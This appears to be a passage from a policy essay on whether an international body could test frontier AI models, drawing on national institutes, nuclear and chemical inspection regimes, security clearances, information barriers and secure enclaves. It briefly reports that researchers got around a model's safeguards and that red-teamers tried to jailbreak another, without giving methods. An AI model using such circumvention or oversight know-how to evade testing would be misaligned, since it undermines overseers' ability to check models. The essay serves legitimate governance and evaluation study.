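According to Cartwright's *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), the evidence must show that the policy can play the same causal role widely enough to include both places, and that the new place has all the supporting conditions. Access plausibly plays the same role everywhere, because companies in any country would rather hear about a flaw before release than after. It is much less certain that an international body would have all the supporting conditions.

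Hardie and Cartwright also recommend imagining that the plan has already failed and asking how. For an international testing body, this exercise suggests two possible causes of failure that a success rate would not show. The US government might have told American developers to withhold their models, as it briefly did with AISI in September 2026, or the governing board might have spent a year arguing about which tests to allow.

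Findley and colleagues also think that forecasters should carry over mechanisms, rather than precise figures, from one setting to another. Even with real data, a prediction of exactly 0.3 would deserve little trust. The formula is more useful for checking an argument, because whoever makes the argument has to state which features matter and where each number comes from.

### Failing with every advantage

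If the national institutes failed despite their advantages, that would be weak grounds for predicting that an international body without those advantages would fail too. Levy, in *Case Studies*, calls this form of argument the "inverse Sinatra inference", after the song about New York: if I cannot make it there, I cannot make it anywhere. A theory becomes doubtful if it fails in the case where it was most likely to succeed. Levy adds that such tests need fairly precise predictions and accurate measurement. The national institutes' record offers neither, since outsiders can rarely tell what a developer changed after a test.

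The sceptic's argument holds only if every national feature helps or makes no difference, and the new body has no advantages of its own. If both conditions are met, the national success rate is a ceiling for the international body's. But a ceiling of 0.3, for example, would still allow success in almost a third of cases. The sceptic's "surely" would be justified only if the national institutes nearly always failed.

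The condition that every feature helps is easy to accept without thinking. In *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy*, Cartwright and Stegenga (2011) warn against assuming that adding a good thing can only improve the result. In their example, an industrial magnet may be strong enough to lift a car, but not if somebody has put the magnet's heavy packing case in the boot. Similarly, a classified partnership gives testers secret information but limits what they may publish, and closeness to a company makes access easier but criticism more awkward.

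Whether a feature helps can also depend on the job. Suppose that bodies with home-country developers have a 0.8 chance of getting models early, compared with 0.3 for other bodies, but only a 0.2 chance of persuading a rival government that their findings are honest, compared with 0.5 for the others. National institutes would then usually fail to persuade rival governments, and a body without home-country developers would have a better chance.

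The new body might also have a feature that no national institute has, such as a mandate from rival states. The national record would then provide no information about how much that feature helps.

What failure shows depends mostly on the reason for it, and so does what success shows. Imagine two views that seem equally likely at first. On one, the institutes' methods work anywhere, and a national institute succeeds with probability 0.8. On the other, the methods need national features, and a national institute, which has them, succeeds with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the belief that the methods work anywhere after a national success:

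(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53

After a national failure, the belief is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40.

Neither result moves the belief far from 0.5, because a national institute is about as likely to succeed on one view as on the other. Raising the belief above 0.9 would take 17 independent national successes in a row, and results are unlikely to be independent among institutes that share tools and run tests together. A result from a single body without national features would be far more informative. If that body had a 0.8 chance of success on the first view and 0.2 on the second, one success would raise the belief to 0.8 and one failure would lower it to 0.2.

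But the example leaves out the possibility that this kind of testing doesn't work for anyone, perhaps because models change faster than the tests. That possibility makes the sceptic's argument attractive. The table adds it to the other two, gives each of the three a starting probability of one third, and shows how a single national result changes those probabilities.

| View | Chance that a national institute succeeds | Chance that an international body succeeds | Belief after a national success | Belief after a national failure |
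|---|---|---|---|---|
| The methods work anywhere | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| The methods need national features | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| The methods hardly work for anyone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The international body's overall chance of success starts at 0.37. A national failure cuts it to 0.22 and a national success raises it to 0.49. The sceptic is therefore partly right. National failure is bad news for an international body, mainly because it suggests that nobody can do the job. AISI's successes are likewise good news mainly because they suggest that the job can be done, but they do little to show whether it can be done without a state's backing.

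### The nuclear comparison

People who argue about international AI bodies mostly use analogies, most often to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some are about the early years of nuclear technology, before and just after the first bomb, and others are about strategy between rival powers, international institutions or domestic safety rules.

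The works on institutions repeatedly discuss the IAEA and the objections to copying it. Hatz reports that critics point out that the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Private companies also play a much larger part in AI than they did in early nuclear technology, and AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger.

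These differences are real, but listing them doesn't settle whether a lesson carries over. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, New York differs from Los Angeles in thousands of ways, but only age mattered. They complain that researchers would rather list threats to an inference than state the assumptions under which it would hold, because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism. The same habit shows in the debate about an "IAEA for AI". The fact that uranium is a physical material matters greatly to an inspector who has to account for it, but hardly at all to an office that keeps a register of incidents.

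The better works in Hatz's review examine why a nuclear method succeeded and whether the same conditions exist in AI. Sastry and colleagues, for example, compare advanced computer chips with uranium because both are essential physical inputs, and few suppliers make the chips. But they note that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that uranium has no equivalent of a finished model that thieves could copy. Baker concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than some nuclear problems that states have already solved, if inspectors concentrate on hardware and states prepare the methods early.

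Hatz herself defends the analogy. She thinks many authors use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what not to do, and to make ambitious proposals seem thinkable, and that none of these purposes requires AI and nuclear technology to be very similar. She is right about the ambitious proposals. In 1946 the United States proposed handing control of dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority, which shows that a government can make such an offer, whatever the technology.

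A warning drawn from a failed institution is also a prediction, so applying it elsewhere requires as much care as applying a lesson from a success. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look equally unfair to rivals. That is plausible, but it assumes that China today would react as Stalin's government did. Some of the rejected plan's other problems, such as the start of the Cold War, may have no close parallel now.

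Nuclear history also happened only once. Hatz notes that several authors acknowledge this, and that nobody can observe how the 1940s would have gone under a different plan. The choice of period also matters. Earlier studies looked mostly at the 1940s, while more recent ones look at the IAEA and later treaties. She suggests the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

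Her review finds the most optimism in works on domestic safety rules, which borrow from nuclear and aviation regulators. That makes sense, because the institutions being compared share at least one important feature. A national AI regulator would have a state's legal power behind it, as a nuclear regulator does.

Many of the works on international institutions conclude that no existing body is worth copying whole, and several propose combining functions from different ones, such as inspections from the IAEA and scientific assessment from the IPCC. This is sensible, but a function may not work without the conditions that supported it in the original institution. The IAEA inspects under agreements with each state, and an AI inspectorate modeled on it would need its own agreements.

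## Legal power over AI developers

A state can order a company operating in its territory to hand over a model or keep one off the market. An intergovernmental body has no territory, so it lacks this power. The national institutes hold almost none of it themselves, which makes it harder to say how much their record depends on it.

### What a home state can do to a developer

The mildest of these powers is to demand information. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make the developers of the largest models report their safety test results to the government. The requirement lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

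A government is also a large customer and can attach conditions to what it buys. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth announced companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to every defence contractor, as well as its own contracts with the Pentagon. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The government used its buying power to seek fewer restrictions on a model, so a state's power over a developer doesn't always serve safety.

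A state can also stop a company from supplying a model. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive to put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The administration had already tried and failed to get the company to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. After receiving the letter, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

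The case against the models came from Amazon. Rasser writes that the company's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards, and that its chief executive told the treasury secretary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in defending its product, and the government has not published its evidence.

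The legal basis was uncertain too. The government relied on a 2018 export control law and its "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it. But a Harvard Law Review analysis cited by Rasser notes that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question into a model on an American server. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June. Despite the uncertain legal basis, Anthropic obeyed the order on the Friday evening, though it objected.

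In late June the government let a few approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) had reported a few days earlier that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government. Anthropic made four commitments to the government, including one to give government testers more access to models before release, according to GovConWire.

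The national institutes seem to have played little part in the decision. Anthropic says that testers from the US government, AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak. The government then acted on a rival developer's report within about a day. Rasser complains that the United States has no trusted, standard process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create an agency to do this. An international body might also have been useful for checking the evidence.

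### What the June order would have done to an international staff

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls applied to all locations outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it, and covered foreign governments as well as companies and individuals. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access.

If an international body had been testing Mythos 5 from an office in Vienna that Friday, all its staff would have had to stop, including the Americans, because Vienna is outside the United States. If the office had been in San Francisco, only the Americans could have continued, and a report written by them alone would not reassure China. Testing the model remotely on Anthropic's machines, as institutes usually do, would not have helped, because the controls applied to people as well as to copies of the model.

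AISI's British staff came under the same terms, so even an institute backed by a friendly government was exposed to the same risk. It was exposed again in the autumn, when the US government briefly held up AISI's access to new models. The British government could negotiate with the US over testers from one allied country, but an international body would be negotiating for staff from dozens of countries, some of them American rivals.

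A licence exception could be a remedy. Lutnick's letter required a licence for foreigners' access, and American export regulations already contain an exception for items that the IAEA, Euratom and the chemical weapons inspectorate need for their official work. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for the staff of an AI testing body without the United States joining a new treaty. The department could also withdraw the exception, but the government would then have to decide to exclude the body, whereas in June the body would have lost access as a side effect of an order aimed at somebody else.

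### Voluntary testing under a powerful government

CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, like AISI's. Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing because Congress has not passed any of the bills that would grant it. The agreements its predecessor made with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 did not require anyone to publish test results, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the other frontier developers had not signed agreements.

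But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Lutnick, who signed the letter of 12 June, heads that department. CAISI said in May that under his direction it had become the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Because the department also controls exports, a developer that turns down CAISI's testers is refusing its own export regulator.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the shutdown. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable ones. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign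 communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are above it. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose.

A clause in the order rules out any mandatory licence for new models. The order does not mention CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. So even within the American government, the body whose job is to measure AI doesn't control the most important measurement.

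The Congressional Research Service warned that the design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that independent research centres with secure facilities assess the process.

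Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said in early August that the framework was finished on time. The administration had still not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to an international body, which could negotiate an agreement with a developer and then discover that the developer had already promised the US government not to share its models.

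Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that the framework also leaves out open models and relies on cooperation from developers, so it is poorly suited to dealing with Chinese ones. The US government cannot order a company in Beijing to submit a model for testing.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the American system is voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is that on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The think tank is a critic of the administration, and it has to infer that OpenAI feared similar treatment. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly called the limited launch "bad news",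 so he evidently did not want it.

This evidence suggests that legal power matters less for getting access to a model than for delaying its release. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to American testing in 2024, well before the government had shown any willingness to pull a model, and AISI has obtained access from American companies that Britain cannot compel to provide it. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI a day after reports that the White House was considering mandatory review, but negotiations with three companies must have started earlier, so the timing is little evidence that the reports led them to sign. In the two clearest cases of a government keeping a finished model from the public, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the developer's home state intervened, and no national institute is known to have asked for the delay. The institutes' record therefore gives an international body some reason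 to expect access, but little reason to expect companies to delay a release at its request.

### From treaty to inspection

An intergovernmental body usually has legal power over a company only through the company's government, and that power starts with a treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each state without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans those weapons and requires its members to accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

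A treaty binds states, so a factory owner has no duty to international inspectors until national law creates one. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires each member to pass its own law, with criminal penalties, and to set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. States can use these laws to take back some of what they conceded in the treaty. The 1998 US law, for example, lets the president refuse an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no such right.

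The state must then declare what there is to inspect. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the inventory that a nuclear facility must compile, which lists every item of nuclear material by type, quantity, location and physical form, and any changes since the last report. The IAEA compares this with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing. An equivalent for AI would be a confidential list of the chips, servers and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates this as hardly feasible in the short term, because it requires a central body with the power to make developers report, and no such body exists.

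Declarations are also unreliable because a state that wants to cheat will leave something out. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to those the inspectors visited. The agency later drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks that the supply of AI chips is easier to monitor than the nuclear supply chain, because so few companies make them, and that inspectors could keep track of the ten largest data centres. Keeping track of the hundredth largest would be much harder. It would also be much harder to find out whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its work, because the change would not necessarily show up on a list of hardware.

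An inspector can visit only after that, and the state has a say in who comes. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the agency proposes a named inspector and the state has 30 days to accept or object. If the state objects, the agency must propose somebody else. The state can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. If it refuses so many people that inspections suffer, the agency's board of states can take up the matter. In September 2023 Iran used its right to object to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, about a third of the core group working there. The IAEA protested, but the text of Iran's agreement allowed the exclusions.

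A state's right to reject individual inspectors would matter more for AI than it does for uranium. Skilled testers are so scarce that a state might cripple a team by rejecting five of them, without refusing an inspection. It would also have respectable-sounding reasons, such as a tester's former job at a rival company. An AI treaty could copy the chemical weapons rule, under which a state automatically accepts an inspector unless it objects in writing within 30 days. The treaty could also limit the number of objections rather than ban them, since few governments would agree to a rule with no right to object.

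The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, with only 12 hours' notice from the inspectors. The country concerned may protect secrets unrelated to the complaint, but it may not refuse the inspectors entry. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

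If the inspectors find a violation, they have to refer it to states. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that both the IAEA and the OPCW depend on the UN Security Council and member states for serious penalties. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked stronger penalties. The United States and China would not need another country's support in the Council, because they have their own vetoes.

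Much useful work needs none of these steps. Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check states' nuclear programmes, and considers its database of public information the easiest to copy. Twice a day, the agency's software gathers material such as news reports, scientific papers and company announcements, and analysts check what it finds. A version for AI would need no consent from states or companies. The IAEA also accepts voluntary reports, such as details of trade that a state has no duty to declare. Krawec thinks AI developers might provide something similar to avoid stricter laws, which again depends on some government being able to pass such laws.

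### Inspectors with a direct right of entry

Euratom, the European atomic energy community, shows that states can create a much stronger inspectorate if they want to. Its 1957 treaty lets the European Commission send inspectors into member states and gives those inspectors access at all times to the places, records and people they need for their checks. The Commission has to consult a state before an inspector's first visit, but not before later visits by the same person. State officials may accompany the inspectors as long as this does not delay the inspectors.

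If a company or a state resists, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards. It can also punish a company directly by putting it under outside management for up to four months or withdrawing its nuclear material. The IAEA has no comparable powers. The EU's AI Act extends this kind of supranational power to AI by letting the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, restrict them on the European market and impose fines.

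These powers depend on conditions that a global body would lack. Euratom's six founding states were neighbours building common institutions at the same time, including a court whose rulings they had agreed to obey. Even they exempted military material from inspection. A similar exemption for AI would be much harder to apply, because the same model can write a shop's marketing copy and look for weaknesses in a foreign power's network. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out could describe almost any frontier model as a defence project.

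### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would rely on the legal power of its member states and have none of its own. Member states would agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI, and each would apply them to its own companies through its own laws and regulator. The organisation would then examine each state, rather than individual companies or models, and certify it if its rules and enforcement were good enough.

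A country that failed certification would face trade restrictions from other countries. They could ban imports of products that contain, or were made with, AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. There are precedents in other fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them.

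The most promising design for a body without jurisdiction is probably one in which national institutes keep doing the tests, with their own staff and contacts, and the international body checks that the tests are sound. Its auditors would have little need to see inside a model, so fewer secrets would be at risk. The design is also compatible with what some Americans want for domestic reasons. Rasser's proposed agency, for example, would leave room for the United States and its allies to recognise each other's reviews.

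The American system of 2026 would be difficult to certify. An auditor would have to assess an unpublished framework that rests on a classified benchmark, even though the actual restrictions came through an export control letter. The auditor could hardly conclude that the United States was following a rule, even if it appeared strict.

Trade penalties are also weakest against the United States and China, where they would matter most. If a small country with one AI company lost its certificate, the company's customers could switch to an American or Chinese supplier. But if the United States lost its certificate, every other member would have to choose between breaking its own import rules and giving up the software that its hospitals and banks run on. Threatening to withhold chips would not deter the United States either, because American companies design most of them. The scheme might therefore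 bring dozens of smaller states up to a common standard while leaving the United States and China to decide for themselves whether to meet it.

### How firmly a treaty binds

A treaty is harder to abandon than a voluntary agreement or an executive order. A company can stop cooperating with AISI whenever it likes, and a new president can end an executive order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's. Leaving a treaty takes longer and attracts more attention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that justify leaving, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. Between announcing its departure from Euratom in 2017 and leaving in 2020, Britain had to build a national inspection system and negotiate a new agreement with the IAEA. A treaty on AI could also place the same duty on every developer in the member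 states, including those that would never volunteer.

A government that hosts AI developers can refuse to sign a treaty, and the treaty's provisions would then not apply to those companies. It can also sign but reserve the right to refuse inspections, or withdraw later. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, under a president who thought its inspections were too weak. The deal was easier to abandon because it was a political agreement, not a ratified treaty. Wasil notes that the other parties kept supporting it, though it was much weaker without the United States.

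The June order may have made both outcomes more likely. Brookings (2026) argues that it strengthened other governments' desire for AI that does not depend on Washington. Some may respond by supporting a treaty that would limit one state's power over everyone's access, and others by funding their own models instead. In either case, an international body would still need American consent to enter an American laboratory, whether through a treaty or from a government that chose not to interfere when a company let the testers in.

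## Security clearances and testing that keeps secrets hidden

Even a government that lets international testers examine its companies' models will want to limit what they learn. A national institute can use staff vetted by its own government. But the United States and China have no vetting system that both would trust, so a body that included both would have to check some things without seeing them.

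### What a clearance covers

People cannot apply for a security clearance themselves and must be sponsored by an employer that handles secrets. A government agency then investigates the person's past, and an official decides whether the state can trust them. In Britain, a Security Check allows regular access to secret material, while regular access to top secret material requires Developed Vetting, which includes a long interview about money, relationships and private habits.

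A clearance sets the highest level of classified information a person may see, but it does not give access to everything up to that level. The holder must also need the information for her work, and some subjects have extra rules. For example, a separate law covers American nuclear weapon designs, and the Department of Energy grants separate clearances for them.

Nationality matters partly because vetting officers need records they can check, and they can rarely get these from an unfriendly country. A foreigner may also owe duties to another state. A 2017 Chinese law, for example, obliges citizens to assist their country's intelligence work. The United States reserves full clearances for its own citizens, with a narrow exception for foreigners with rare skills. Britain is more flexible but usually expects several years of residence.

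Most AI tests don't require a security clearance. Testers who look for jailbreaks or measure how well a model persuades people handle material that is commercially sensitive but not a state secret, and they sign a confidentiality agreement with the developer. AISI published a long description of even its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy.

Evaluators need a security clearance when the correct answers are secret. For example, someone has to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's advice on building one would work. Evaluators also need a clearance when the test takes place in a classified facility, whatever the questions are. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for such tests, and Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that evaluators from other US agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

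Biology is less clear-cut. Much of the relevant knowledge is in scientific journals, but someone trying to make a dangerous virus would still benefit from a list of the questions that best reveal whether a model could help them. An international body could use these questions to test models without cleared staff if it guarded the list well.

### Cleared staff at NATO and the EU

International bodies can have cleared staff, and NATO and the European Union both rely on them. Each member state, rather than the organisation, vets its own citizens and certifies that they may see NATO or EU secrets up to a given level. An EU institution then authorises access for its own officials based on that certification. A Portuguese official can read a secret Polish document in Brussels because all the members have agreed on minimum standards for vetting people and storing papers.

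The EU's AI Office could use this system because it is part of the European Commission. A new testing body whose members were all allies could copy the system.

The system depends on trust among members, who sometimes fail to protect each other's secrets. In 2009 an Estonian court convicted Herman Simm, the former head of the defence ministry department responsible for protecting NATO secrets, of passing them to Russia. NATO survived the damage because its members still trusted each other's intentions. An organisation that included the United States and China would start without that trust. A Chinese vetting certificate would mean that China considered the holder loyal to China, so it would do little to reassure the United States.

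The obstacle is therefore having rivals as members. Founders could avoid it by admitting only allies, but they would lose the chance to check Chinese models with China's consent, and China would have no reason to believe their findings about American models.

The IAEA has sometimes found a compromise between these choices. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, it turned out to have drawings of a warhead. Agency staff from nuclear-armed states, who had worked on weapons before they joined, examined the drawings and put them under seal. An AI body could also employ a few such people, but their colleagues and the rival governments on the board would have to take their conclusions on trust.

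### Keeping secrets in a mixed organisation

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement forbids the agency to pass on what it learns from a state, except to staff who need the information and, within limits, to its board. A state can also keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors may read them as often as necessary. AI testing is usually similar, since the model stays on the developer's machines. Krawec thinks developers would be more willing to give an international body a list of their hardware if the body kept the list as confidential as the IAEA keeps states' declarations.

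Such rules bind the staff more firmly than the member states. The IAEA's restricted reports on Iran have often reached journalists on the day the board received them. A developer would therefore want to know whether the governments on an AI body's board could read about flaws in its model before it had fixed them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Employees of the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention's inspections, sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW also grants its own clearances, and it must notify a state at least 30 days before an employee gets access to confidential information about that state's activities. These clearances cover what states have told the OPCW, so they would not give an inspector access to an American intelligence file.

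If an employee leaks a secret, the OPCW can discipline him and, in serious cases, waive his immunity so that a national court can try him. But under the annex the organisation is not liable, so a chemical company that loses a valuable recipe this way can't claim damages from it. An AI developer might refuse the same terms for a model that cost billions of dollars to build.

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that let a site protect secrets irrelevant to the check. During a challenge inspection, staff at a chemical site may remove papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings. Because the inspectors choose which ones, the staff can't be sure that a building with evidence of a violation will go uninspected.

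At an AI company, covered screens and logged-off computers would hide most of what the inspectors had come to see. Managed access might still work at a data centre, where inspectors could count chips without learning whose data the chips were processing, but it would be of little use for testing a model.

The limits on chemical samples are more promising. The OPCW's inspectors can run their portable instruments in a "blinded" mode, where software compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so the inspectors never see the other ingredients, which might reveal a company's recipe. In the 1990s the United States and Russia tried something much harder with plutonium.

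### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative to find out how the IAEA could permanently monitor some of the plutonium that the two countries' weapons programmes no longer needed after the Cold War. The plutonium's shape, mass and composition could reveal how to design a warhead. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project throughout its six years, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire weapons, and that this ban logically covers giving secrets to an international agency.

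The participants decided early to accept secret objects for monitoring without trying to prove that these were warheads or warhead parts, because proof would have required far more sensitive measurements. They looked for an instrument that could not reveal anything secret, but found none that was suitable. The IAEA's normal instruments were reliable but measured too much. The solution was an information barrier, equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

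What went in was a sealed container. An operator placed it in a shielded chamber, where one detector measured gamma rays, whose energies show which isotopes (varieties) of plutonium are present. Another counted neutrons, which together with the gamma readings gave the mass. Computers behind the barrier then used the readings to answer three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is there less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239, as in weapons-grade material?
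3. Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed threshold?

The inspector saw a green or red light for each answer. She did not see the object or the readings.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how the designers tried to keep secret readings inside the equipment. The computers had no hard drives and held secret data only in memory that lost its contents when the power went off. Operators could give instructions only through simple switches. If anybody opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power.

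An inspector who suspects that the host has rigged the device has little reason to trust a green light. The designers therefore added an open mode for plutonium that was not secret, in which the inspector could see the full readings and compare them with the lights. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode was in use, so it would have been hard for the host to program the equipment to cheat only on secret objects.

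Russian scientists finished a complete version in 2009, seven years after the project had ended, and demonstrated it that June at Sarov, a closed nuclear weapons centre. The American observers had to stay in a conference room outside the secure area. According to *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, the Americans followed the work by telephone and watched videos of it each afternoon. To check that the videos were genuine, they handed over objects the Russians could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them on the screen. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera.

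The device showed the correct lights for all seven measurements of test objects. These included plutonium sources of 1 and 3.5 kilograms, and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The mass threshold was 2 kilograms, so only the larger source turned all three lights green. The equipment also shut down properly when the testers opened a door or cut the power.

The result was good, but the test was easy. The only measurement in secure mode used a source whose contents everyone already knew. The Russians had made another source with a mass of two kilograms and an isotope ratio of 0.10, almost exactly on both thresholds, where a wrong answer is most likely. Kondratov and colleagues describe no measurement of it.

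### Problems that remained

The hardest problem was getting both sides to trust the same machine. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the host has to be sure the machine protects sensitive information, and the monitor has to be able to trust it. In *Verification Is Possible*, Mayhew (2021) describes what might have happened if the IAEA had supplied the equipment. The Americans or Russians would have examined it using secret methods, and might have rejected it without saying why or even giving it back. If they had accepted it, the IAEA would have had to make sure that they had not altered it.

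The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, which was probably the only fair arrangement, but the project ended before they could do so. American and Russian scientists continued the work without the IAEA. The IAEA would still have to satisfy itself about the device before using it.

Secrecy also made faults hard to find. Langner and colleagues report that two earlier American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode but not in open mode. The engineers had no diagnostic information in secure mode, so they took a long time to track down the causes.

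The method covered plutonium but not the enriched uranium that is also used in weapons. The parties never agreed on when they could regard material as permanently unusable for weapons, or on an official cost, though one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year. Each state would have chosen which containers to submit, so a green light would have confirmed what was in a container but not whether the state had kept plutonium elsewhere.

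Technical problems did not end the project, however. Shea writes that by November 2001 Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model legal agreement. But a separate plutonium deal between them had already diverted political attention, and the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. In 2002 the governments declared the project a success and closed it. Its working group reported that it had found no technical obstacle to using the methods, which was generous, since the complete device did not exist yet. Mayhew thinks political will ran out before the technical and legal work was done, but that the remaining disputes could probably have been resolved with more time.

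He advises doing the technical work before there is political support for an agreement, because the support may not last long enough for engineers starting from nothing to finish. A later conference paper, also called *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), counts 98 joint events over six years. Governments that wanted something similar for AI could not expect to develop it during a summit.

### Testing a model inside a sealed computer

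In AI testing, the developer wants to keep the model's weights secret. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run it. The tester wants to keep the questions secret, because if the developer sees them, they may end up in the training data for its next model, even by accident, and a good score would then mean little. Questions written by a weapons laboratory might also reveal what a government knows.

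Testers normally send their questions to the developer's machines and rely on the developer's promise not to store them. *Position* (2025) argues that this and other current methods protect testers' secrets particularly poorly. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it, could protect both the developer and the tester. Trask and colleagues explain how they can use one. Either party starts the enclave, and the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running in it. Both check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to. The developer then uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted. Each reviews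 the code the other wants to run, and nothing runs until both approve. The enclave then sends the results to whomever the parties have chosen and shuts down.

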